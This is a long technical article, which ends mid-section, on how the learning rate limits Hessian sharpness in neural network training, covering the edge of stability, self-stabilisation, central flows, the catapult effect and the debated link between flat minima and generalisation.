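# Learning Rate, Flat Minima and Generalisation in Neural Networks

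## Learning rate, curvature and the flat-minima hypothesis

The learning rate sets how far a neural network's weights move at each step of training. A minimum is a set of weights with low training loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, which dates from the 1990s, networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning that they do better on data not used in training. This hypothesis is often paired with the claim that a larger learning rate moves training towards flatter minima. Together, the two claims would explain why a large learning rate often produces a better network. Wang and Roberts (2024) claim in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* that large learning rates make training unstable, and that the instabilities push the weights into flatter regions, which leads to better test results.

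### Loss, gradient and test error

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its training loss L(θ) is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the training examples when the weights are θ. Each choice of weights has one loss, so the losses form a surface over the space of weights, and training is a search for a low point on it.

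The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of that surface, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η is also called the step size. Full-batch training computes the gradient on all the training data. Mini-batch training, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes it on a random part of the data, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

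Users of a network care about its performance on new inputs. Researchers estimate this by setting some examples aside and measuring the loss on them (the test loss) or the share of wrong answers (the test error). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that a modern network has many minima with similar training loss but very different loss on fresh data. Since training loss does not distinguish these minima, one proposal is to use their flatness to predict which will perform better on new inputs.

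### Why the learning rate limits curvature

Take a network with a single weight θ and the loss L = λθ²/2, a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number λ is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature: a large λ means a narrow valley. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Each step multiplies the weight θ by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps it is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. The weight shrinks towards the minimum if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and λ means ηλ < 2. If ηλ > 2, the factor is below −1, and each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and further away from it.

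If λ = 100, the critical learning rate is 2/100 = 0.02. With η = 0.019, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so a weight that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. With η = 0.021, about a tenth larger, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1. The same weight grows to 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty, and the loss rises from 50 to about 689,000.

Real networks have many weights, and their curvature differs by direction. The Hessian matrix records this curvature. Its entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent splits into a separate one-weight problem along each eigenvector, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make the whole process diverge.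 *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22, and both directions converge. At η = 0.11 it is about 18, so the error along the steeper direction grows by a fifth at every step, while the other direction still converges.

The learning rate η limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a quadratic valley whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, any displacement along the steepest direction, however small, grows with each step. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore lowers the limit on curvature from 200 to 20. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η in its standard form, or 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9.

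The threshold 2/η is an upper limit on curvature, so it excludes sharp minima at large learning rates but doesn't explain why a small learning rate should end in a sharp one, since a small η permits both flat and sharp minima. The loss of a neural network is also not quadratic. The threshold holds for a local quadratic approximation with the same slope and Hessian, but experiments are needed to determine what training does on the true surface after the curvature passes 2/η.

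### Three measures of sharpness

The most common measure of sharpness is λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which determines stability. "Sharpness" without further qualification means this number. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, accounts for curvature in every direction. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) uses the trace and shows that it equals the average squared sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights when the network fits every training example exactly under a squared-error loss.

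A third measure dispenses with the Hessian and asks how much the loss can rise if one moves the weights by a distance of at most ρ:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for small ρ the rise in loss is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. The rise is largest, at ρ²λmax/2, when δ points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Adding independent random noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight gives an average rise of ρ²tr(H)/2. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) derive both formulas in a more general form in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They also note that away from a minimum, the worst-case measure for small ρ mostly reflects the size of the gradient instead of the curvature.

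The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, and the Hessian's trace can rank the sharpness of two minima in opposite orders. Suppose one Hessian has a single eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01, and another has a thousand eigenvalues of 1. The first is a hundred times sharper by λmax, but the second is about nine times sharper by the trace (1,000 against 110). The first is closer to the Hessians of trained networks, which Huang and Deng (2026) describe in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* as having a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero.

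Curvature also depends on the choice of loss. Once a network classifies every example correctly, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls towards zero as the network grows more confident, and the curvature falls with it. Chen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Granziol showing that large weights can make such a network look flat even though it generalises poorly.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, so researchers estimate λmax without computing the full matrix. They start from a random vector v and compute the product Hv by differentiating the inner product of the gradient with v, which takes about two backward passes through the network according to *Taming Curvature* (2026). They then rescale the result to length one and repeat the process with it in place of v. The vector turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor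 by which H stretches it approaches λmax.

### Arguments for flat minima

The oldest argument for the flat-minima hypothesis comes from information theory. The minimum description length principle ranks models by the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe its errors on the data. A model that needs many bits can fit accidents of the training sample. Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) connected it to the shape of the loss surface, defining a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can be rounded without changing the error much, so they take few bits to describe.

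Their coding scheme shows the size of the saving. It starts with the interval of values that a weight might take and halves it repeatedly, recording each time which half holds the weight, until the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance. If weights range from −4 to 4 and a weight can move by 0.5 either way without noticeably changing the outputs, four bits are enough. If it can move by only 1/2048, the scheme may need fourteen, a difference of ten thousand bits over a thousand weights. Up to a constant, the total number of bits is the negative logarithm of the volume of the box that the tolerances span, so the simplest network is the one with the largest box.

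Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that searches for large boxes in weight space. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error, ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new method from the same starting weights ended within 0.25 points of it. The result is clear but small, and the method also switched off all but one of the twenty hidden units, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network. The argument itself also has a weakness, because precision depends on the units used for the weights, and rescaling a network's layers can change its curvature without changing its outputs.

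A more visual argument has had wider influence. In it, the training loss is a curve with one wide and one narrow valley of equal depth, and the test loss is the same curve shifted slightly sideways. The test loss is then barely higher than the training loss at the bottom of the wide valley but far higher at the bottom of the narrow one. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) includes a sketch of this kind alongside experiments in which large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on choosing learning rates automatically, uses the same idea when it approximates the test loss at the trained weights θ* by the training loss at θ* + Δθ, where Δθ is the sideways shift. The Taylor expansion used above then bounds the extra loss by λmax‖Δθ‖²/2. For a shift of 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.5 when the curvature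 is 100 and at most 0.005 when it is 1.

This reasoning assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted horizontally, and that the shift is about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one. Chen and colleagues find no principled justification for this assumption. If the test loss instead equals the training loss plus some function, the gap at a minimum is the value of that function there, whatever the curvature. Suppose a model with one weight has training loss λθ²/2 and test loss λθ²/2 + bθ, so that the two differ by a tilt. The test minimum is at −b/λ, which is closer to the training minimum when the curvature λ is higher, and the trained weight θ = 0 has a test loss b²/(2λ) above the best achievable. With b = 1, this excess is 0.005 at curvature 100 and 0.5 at curvature 1, the reverse of what an equal shift predicts. Assuming an equal tilt at both minima is no better justified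 than assuming an equal shift, and which is closer to the truth depends on the data and the network.

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, their first paper on the idea, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber listed a "closeness assumption" that weights fitting the training sample lie near weights that the full data would favour. This assumption alone does not determine the shape of the test loss.

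PAC-Bayes bounds replace the picture with a theorem. The name joins "probably approximately correct" learning to Bayesian statistics. Instead of judging one set of weights w, the theorem judges a cloud of networks made by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the result so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, the average true loss of the cloud is at most

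L(w) + (average rise in training loss across the cloud) + 4√[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m]

The middle term is a form of sharpness, roughly σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. The last term grows with the distance of the weights from zero relative to the width of the cloud. A wide cloud makes the last term small, but it also raises the training loss substantially unless the minimum is flat. With m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and ‖w‖² = 100, the last term is about 1.27 at σ = 0.1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.2, the last term falls to about 0.64.

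This is the firmest of the three arguments, but it supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. Sharpness appears in the bound only together with the size of the weights, and Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the pairing as a strength, since a simple rescaling that lowers one term often raises the other. An upper bound also does not show that the quantity in it tracks test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity. A larger VC dimension gives a looser bound, but in practice it usually goes with better generalisation.

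### Three questions to keep apart

A higher learning rate could lower the curvature that training reaches and improve test results without the lower curvature causing the improvement. Much of the literature infers the causal claim from the two effects, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton's *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) is valuable partly for separating them. Training the same network at several learning rates and recording λmax and test error for each can settle whether the two effects occur, but not whether one causes the other. The learning rate also changes the path that training takes and how far it gets in a given time, and either change could improve the network even if the lower curvature has no effect.

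Researchers differ in how strongly they link flatness to generalisation. Cohen and colleagues, whose experiments concern the threshold 2/η, state that they claim no connection between sharpness and generalisation. Wang and Roberts do claim one, but report that the rotation of the Hessian's eigenvectors during training sometimes predicts test results better than sharpness does. Huang and Deng call the link a heuristic, but judge that the evidence on training dynamics reinforces it, because SGD tends to end in flatter regions than full-batch training at the same learning rate. That evidence concerns where training ends up. Testing whether flatness itself helps requires varying the curvature at a fixed learning rate, or the learning rate at a fixed curvature, to see which of the two the test error follows.

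## Full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues measured how sharpness changes relative to the stability threshold 2/η as real networks train. They kept the setup simple by running gradient descent on the whole training set at a fixed learning rate. Without mini-batch noise, runs from the same starting weights differ only in their learning rate.

### The rise of sharpness to 2/η

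Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 units each, with the smooth, S-shaped tanh function in every unit. They trained it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, until it classified 99% of them correctly. The loss was mean squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They also ran the experiments with cross-entropy.

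At η = 2/600, about 0.0033, the threshold is 600. Sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then climbed for the rest of the run without reaching 600, a pattern called progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and sharpness reached it partway through training. From that point, Cohen and colleagues tracked the position of the weights along the Hessian's top eigenvector. The weights swung from side to side by growing amounts, as the quadratic model predicts. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

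The loss came back down and kept falling over the following hundreds of steps, with many short rises, whereas on a quadratic surface it would have kept growing. Sharpness stayed at or just above 200 throughout. This phase is called the edge of stability. To check how far the true surface departs from a quadratic one, the team stopped a cross-entropy run at six points and continued it from each on the local quadratic approximation. At steps 200, 400 and 600, before the edge of stability, the two loss curves almost coincided. At steps 800, 1,000 and 1,200, during that phase, the loss on the approximation quickly blew up while training on the real loss kept making progress.

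The pattern held for eleven small networks with different layers and activation functions, each trained with both losses, and for a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) on a text-prediction task. It was strongest in standard image networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. For one of these, a 19-layer convolutional VGG network, the team approximated gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. Sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along this path. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. The threshold at that learning rate is 12.5, about 1/180 of the peak sharpness along gradient flow.

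### What doubling the learning rate does

Sharpness settles near 2/η, which is 200 at η = 0.01, 100 at 0.02 and 50 at 0.04. Runs with a larger learning rate also reach this threshold earlier. When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against the step count multiplied by η, the curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own threshold. Up to that point the runs follow the same path, gradient flow, at speeds proportional to η. A run with a larger η leaves that path earlier, where sharpness is lower.

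Doubling the learning rate therefore halves peak sharpness only if sharpness along gradient flow would have passed both thresholds. Suppose it peaks at 150. Learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01 have thresholds of 400 and 200, so both runs peak at 150. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the peak by a third, to 100, and each further doubling halves it. In this example, peak sharpness doesn't depend on the learning rate below 2/150, or about 0.013, and is inversely proportional to it above that.

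Momentum changes the level at which sharpness settles. In runs at η = 0.01, sharpness still rose to a threshold and levelled off there, but the threshold depended on the type of momentum. At this learning rate and β = 0.9, the threshold is 380 for standard momentum, almost three times the value of about 136 for Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient a little ahead of the current weights.

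### Why training does not diverge

The 2021 experiments did not explain how gradient descent avoids diverging. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains it using the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes as the weights move. A quadratic approximation omits this term and so treats the curvature as fixed.

Take a point θ where the sharpness S equals 2/η, and let u be the top eigenvector there. If the weights have swung a distance x along u, the gradient at their new position is approximately

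∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu drives the weights back across the valley. It changes sign with x, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term ½x²∇S comes from the cubic part of the loss, and it has the same sign on both sides of the valley because x is squared. Since ∇S points towards higher sharpness and gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness at each step. Doubling the width of the oscillation makes this push four times as strong.

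A loss with two weights, x and w, shows the whole cycle:

L = wx²/2 − 50w

Here w is the curvature of the valley in the x direction. The term −50w makes the loss fall as w rises, and so stands in for progressive sharpening. Gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηw)x

w_new = w + η(50 − x²/2)

Let η = 0.01, so that the threshold is 200, and start at w = 200 and x = 0.1. While x is small, w gains about 0.5 per step. Once w is above 200, the swings in x grow, and at w = 210 each step multiplies x by −1.1. After 45 steps, when w is about 221, x passes 10 in size, so x²/2 exceeds 50 and w starts to fall. The swings keep growing until w drops below 200, and reach about 40 at step 54. They bring w down to about 170 by step 61. At that curvature each step multiplies x by −0.7, so the swings shrink and w begins to climb again.

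In a real network, two quantities replace the numbers in this example. Progressive sharpening has strength α = −∇L·∇S, which is positive when a step downhill also raises sharpness. The restoring push has strength β = ‖∇S‖². The two balance when the swing has size √(2α/β), which is 10 in the example.

Damian and colleagues prove, under conditions on the loss, that gradient descent stays close to a second, smoother path for a limited number of steps. Each step on this path follows the gradient and then returns to the nearest stable point, where sharpness is at most 2/η. In effect, gradient descent minimises the loss subject to a limit on sharpness. The loss on the actual path is higher by about x²/η, where x is how far the weights have swung from the valley floor, and this explains the spikes. The constraint blocks movement in only two directions, u and ∇S, so the weights can keep reducing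 the loss in all the others.

In their experiments, the predictions closely matched the measured loss and sharpness of a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and of a two-layer Transformer on sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. After a few cycles, the swings settled at the balance size. The theory assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and covers only the period when a single eigenvalue has crossed the threshold. It also needs a bound on the fourth derivative of the loss. Some of the experiments violated that bound, especially those with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), so the team had to derive more general equations for them.

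For some very small models, gradient descent can be proved to converge to a minimum. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) considers losses of the form l(xy), where x and y are the only weights, and requires that 3(l''')² > l''·l'''' at the minimum of l. If training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold of 2/η, and η is small enough, gradient descent converges to a different minimum, whose sharpness is below 2/η by an amount roughly proportional to η. Most earlier proofs of this kind relied on losses modelled on the squared error, but this condition also covers binary cross-entropy.

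### The average path

With several eigenvalues at the threshold, the swings interact and are often chaotic, and predicting each one is hopeless. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, argued that one need only predict the average path. Averaging the gradient formula above over many swings removes xSu, since x is as often positive as negative. The term with x² survives, and the averaged weights follow the equation

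dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where w now stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared swing. The authors call this smooth path a central flow. Training at the edge of stability thus behaves, on average, like gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, although nobody has put a penalty into the loss.

Because sharpness stays at 2/η, the penalty must lower it exactly as fast as progressive sharpening raises it, which requires σ² = 2α/β. This is the square of the balance size, or 100 in the two-weight example. With this value, the equation removes the part of the gradient that would raise sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η. When sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If several eigenvalues are at 2/η, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ².

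"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tests the equation on a vision Transformer trained to classify a subset of CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. The largest eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900, and the second largest did so at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, whereas gradient flow drifted steadily away from them. The formula for σ² also matched the measured variance of the swings. The paper proves that the loss never rises along the central flow, so a steady decline underlies the jagged training loss curve.

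In this description, a larger η moves the weights faster but shrinks the region of weight space that they can occupy. Staying within that region slows the fall in loss, because the removed part of the gradient would also have lowered the loss. In the VGG network the extra speed far outweighed this slowdown, and η = 0.16 took about a fiftieth of the steps that a stable learning rate would need. The derivation of the central flow is informal, and its support comes from these comparisons with real runs. The match weakens at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

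### When the threshold plays no part

If the learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the peak sharpness along gradient flow, training never reaches the edge of stability, and the learning rate affects only the speed of training. Training at such learning rates is slow. In one set of cross-entropy runs by Cohen and colleagues on the main network, training took 3,700 steps with a stable learning rate and 1,000 with a larger one.

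Some networks hardly sharpen at all. In the 2021 experiments, which varied width from 32 to 1,024 units and depth from one to four hidden layers, sharpness rose less when the network was wide or shallow, or when the dataset was small. In these cases, the learning rates that keep training stable can be quite practical. The width result agrees with theory, since under one standard scaling of the weights, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network does not change during training.

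With cross-entropy, sharpness often falls late in training at any learning rate, because curvature decreases as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, an example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Its decline lowers sharpness even though the outputs keep growing more sensitive to the weights. The sharpness of a finished network can therefore be well below 2/η.

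The most detailed map of these cases dates from 2026. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, including plain gradient steps and several kinds of momentum. They spaced the learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁷ to 1 and gave every run 200,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 images, so the training was mini-batch, but with batches large enough to behave much like the full dataset. They found three regimes, with these boundaries for plain gradient steps on the fully connected network:

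| Learning rate | Sharpness when it settles |
|---|---|
| below 0.00005 | lower than at the start, and falling as η rises |
| 0.00005 to 0.003 | rising with η |
| above 0.003 | close to 2/η, and so falling as η rises |

The runs at very small learning rates probably look flat in the table because they had barely begun, not because small learning rates lead to flat regions. With 200,000 steps at η = 0.00005, the product of step count and learning rate is 10, and at η = 10⁻⁷ it is 0.02. Lee and Lee show that the low-rate runs trace the same sharpness curve when plotted against this product, and that sharpness falls before it rises. The loss had also barely fallen in these runs.

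Lee and Lee's main finding is that progressive sharpening appears only if sharpness settles above its initial value. This is partly true by definition, but it corrects the impression that sharpness always climbs to the threshold from below. If η is large enough that 2/η is below the initial sharpness, training that does not diverge in the first steps must move to a flatter region. For the VGG network, whose initial sharpness was 6.3, this would apply to any learning rate above about 0.32. Lee and Lee also found that below the edge the sharpness curves of all ten optimisers nearly coincided, after adjusting for how much momentum enlarges each step. The shape of the curve differed between the three networks, which suggests that the network and the data determine how far sharpness would rise if unchecked, while the optimiser and learning rate determine where it stops.

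Researchers only partly understand why sharpness rises. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), there are proofs for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them, but no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for learning rates of at least 0.9 and starting weights in a specified range, the sharpness of a very small nonlinear classifier increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. Sharpness increases because training moves the classifier's outputs closer to the boundary between the classes, where the factor p(1 − p), and therefore the curvature of the logistic loss, is largest.

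The rise in sharpness is also not universal. In *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss, sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with an overall downward trend, according to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026).

### What a ceiling on sharpness leaves open

These experiments show that in full-batch training a large enough learning rate limits the sharpness the weights can reach, but not that the weights have reached a broad flat region. At the edge of stability, the loss still slopes down towards sharper regions, and oscillations keep the weights from moving there. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, sharpness immediately began to climb from 200 towards 300. The sharpness of 200 measured just before the cut was accurate for that point, but it reflected the learning rate as much as the surrounding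 loss surface.

The ceiling of 2/η applies to each eigenvalue separately, not to their sum. After the largest eigenvalue reaches 2/η, the next few rise towards the same level. For example, if doubling the learning rate replaces one eigenvalue of 200 with three of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, λmax halves but the trace grows by 100.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues deliberately leave out test error, because the best results on new data usually also require small batches, which their theory does not cover. Damian and colleagues do report one standard setting in which full-batch training generalised better at larger learning rates, and they suggest lower sharpness as the reason. However, they varied only the learning rate, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of sharpness. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) used adaptive step sizes that kept training at the edge of stability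 from the outset, and found that networks that reached the flattest regions too early could learn slowly and generalise badly.

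## Repeated instability and a later cut in the learning rate

Researchers can test whether instability moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss surface by cutting the learning rate and measuring how far sharpness then rises. Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts of the University of Oxford ran this test in a series of papers between 2023 and 2025, building on a 2020 result about networks that begin training with sharpness above the threshold.

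### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinear functions and a single training example, whose input is 1 and whose target is 0. Its output is f and its loss is f²/2. Let λ be the sum of the squared weights divided by n. In this network λ is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the outputs, and in wide networks it behaves much like the Hessian's λmax. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

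f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a wide network f²/n is tiny at first, so λ hardly changes, and f grows if ηλ > 2, like a single weight in a quadratic valley. If the initial curvature λ₀ puts ηλ₀ between 2 and 4, f grows at every step, and f² becomes comparable to n after a number of steps proportional to log n. The second equation then starts to matter. Its last bracket is negative, so λ falls until ηλ is below 2 and f can shrink. The loss first rises and then converges to zero, at a flatter minimum than a small learning rate would have reached. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η exceeds 4/λ₀, the bracket is positive, curvature and loss grow together, and training diverges.

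The same team checked these boundaries on deeper networks with squared-error loss. These included a network with three hidden layers, trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers), trained on CIFAR-10. In both, λ stayed constant early in training if η was below 2/λ₀, and dropped below 2/η if it was above. The rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the theoretical maximum, for reasons the theory does not explain.

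To compare test accuracy fairly, Lewkowycz and colleagues also gave every run the same product of step count and learning rate, and finished all the runs at one low rate. The Wide ResNet still did best with a learning rate above 2/λ₀. For a simpler convolutional network, accuracy was the same at every learning rate up to the maximum and did not correlate with curvature. The catapult is therefore a well-supported account of how training reaches lower curvature, but in this comparison only the Wide ResNet generalised better because of it.

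### One instability, step by step

A catapult happens once, at the start of training. If sharpness starts below the threshold, it rises to the threshold and the spikes recur. In 2024 Wang and Roberts followed a single spike in a network with four hidden layers of 32 units, trained on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used full-batch training, so each epoch, or pass through the data, was one step.

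At epoch 119 the loss was falling and sharpness was rising. Sharpness passed 2/η at epoch 131. Over the next 17 epochs the weights swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss and sharpness rose rapidly. Sharpness began to fall steeply at about epoch 149, and by epoch 154 the weights were in a region flat enough for stable training. The swings died down, progressive sharpening resumed, and another spike eventually followed.

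Two interventions support the view that growth along the sharp directions causes the spikes. When Wang and Roberts blocked all movement along directions whose curvature exceeded the threshold, sharpness rose slowly, as it does at a small learning rate. When they allowed movement only along the sharpest directions, the unstable swings came back.

Damian and colleagues explain the recovery by self-stabilisation, which assumes that progressive sharpening continues during the spike. Wang and Roberts found that the strength of this sharpening, α, was mostly negative during their spikes, and looked instead at the direction of the Hessian's leading eigenvectors. Because the weights alternate between the two sides of the valley, they compared the eigenvectors at every second epoch with those at the start of the spike. As the loss rose, each eigenvector turned steadily away from its original direction.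 The space spanned by the top three changed much less, so the sharp directions were mostly recombining with one another. When Wang and Roberts cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value before the spike ended, the eigenvectors began to turn back at once.

The amount of rotation depends on the learning rate. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, multiplied the learning rate by factors from 0.5 to 2 three epochs before a spike ended, and larger factors produced bigger spikes and more rotation. Wang and Roberts (2023), in *The instabilities of large learning rate training*, compared whole runs of a similar network, which became unstable at η = 0.03. At η = 0.05, the leading eigenvectors after each spike closely resembled those of a stable run at η = 0.01, but above η = 0.20 they were very different. Training thus moved to new sharp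 directions only when the instability was strong.

There is good evidence that eigenvectors rotate during a spike. The claim that this rotation lets training find a flat region and recover is a conjecture, as Wang and Roberts acknowledge. They point out that a very large learning rate also rotates the eigenvectors, but training then diverges.

### The two-weight example

Wang and Roberts illustrate the cycle with a network that has two weights and outputs their product. The loss is L = (θ1θ2)², and training starts at θ1 = −0.1 and θ2 = 10, where the loss is 1. Gradient descent gives

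θ1_new = (1 − 2ηθ2²) θ1

θ2_new = (1 − 2ηθ1²) θ2

The curvature along θ1 is 2θ2², or 200 at the start, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is almost the same. The threshold learning rate is therefore about 2/200 = 0.01.

At η = 0.0095, the first step multiplies θ1 by 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. Later steps do nearly the same, so θ1 shrinks to zero, changing sign at each step. The second weight hardly moves and ends at about 9.99, with a final curvature of 199.6.

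At η = 0.013 the first step multiplies θ1 by −1.6, and the swings grow:

| Step | θ1 | θ2 | Loss | λmax | Angle between top eigenvector and θ1 axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 10.00 | 1 | 200 | 1° |
| 4 | −0.65 | 9.93 | 41 | 201 | 7° |
| 7 | 2.10 | 8.98 | 356 | 192 | 22° |
| 8 | −2.31 | 7.95 | 336 | 162 | 26° |
| 9 | 1.48 | 6.85 | 103 | 110 | 21° |
| 10 | −0.33 | 6.46 | 4 | 84 | 6° |
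| 12 | −0.002 | 6.44 | 0.0002 | 83 | 0° |

While θ1 is small, θ2 stays close to 10 and the curvature barely changes. Each step multiplies θ2 by 1 − 2ηθ1², so once θ1 reaches about 2, θ2 loses over a tenth of its value in a single step. The swings in θ1 stop growing when the curvature, 2θ2², drops below 2/η, which is about 154. By then θ1 is so large that θ2 keeps falling for two more steps, and the curvature ends at 83, far below 2/η.

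The size of this drop has a simple formula. Let D = θ2² − θ1² measure how unequal the two weights are. Substituting the two update rules gives

D_new = (1 − 4η²L) D

At a minimum with θ1 = 0, the curvature is 2D, so the imbalance D determines the final sharpness. Each step reduces D in proportion to the loss. At η = 0.013, the step taken at the peak loss of 356 removes 24% of D, and the whole run removes 59%. At η = 0.0095, the loss never exceeds 1, and the run removes 0.2%. In this example, the spike in the loss causes the flattening, and without a spike the curvature barely changes.

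Apart from a factor of two in the loss, the example is the catapult model with a single hidden unit. It also shows the rotation that Wang and Roberts describe. In the stable run the top eigenvector turns towards the θ1 axis, and in the unstable run it first turns away by up to 26 degrees. Wang and Roberts call this reversal the rotational polarity of eigenvectors, and they prove that it sets in almost exactly at the stability threshold when one weight is much larger than the other. However, the eigenvector is back on the axis by the end, and the formula for D gives the final curvature without using any eigenvector, so nothing in this small case suggests that the rotation causes the flattening it accompanies. Wang and Roberts add that recovery is gradual in the example but abrupt in their real network, so the example may miss part of the mechanism.

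Flatter minima do not generalise better in this example. Every minimum of this loss has θ1θ2 = 0, so the network outputs zero at all of them, whether the curvature is 200 or 83. Gan notes that any loss of the form l(xy) has a curve of minima along which the product xy is constant and the sharpness can be arbitrarily large. Moving along such a curve changes the sharpness but not the outputs. The example shows how instability can lower curvature, but not whether lower curvature helps on new data.

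Even the flattening does not always occur. In *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a family of loss functions, applied to a product of two weights, that rise more or less steeply away from their minima. With the gentler losses, large learning rates produce the catapult and make the two weights more equal in size. With the steeper ones, these effects appear from fewer starting points, and the final sharpness is at most 1/η instead of close to 2/η. In their experiments on neural networks, whether the effects appear also depends on the choice of loss and activation function, and batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, can restore them.

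### How sharp training can become after a cut

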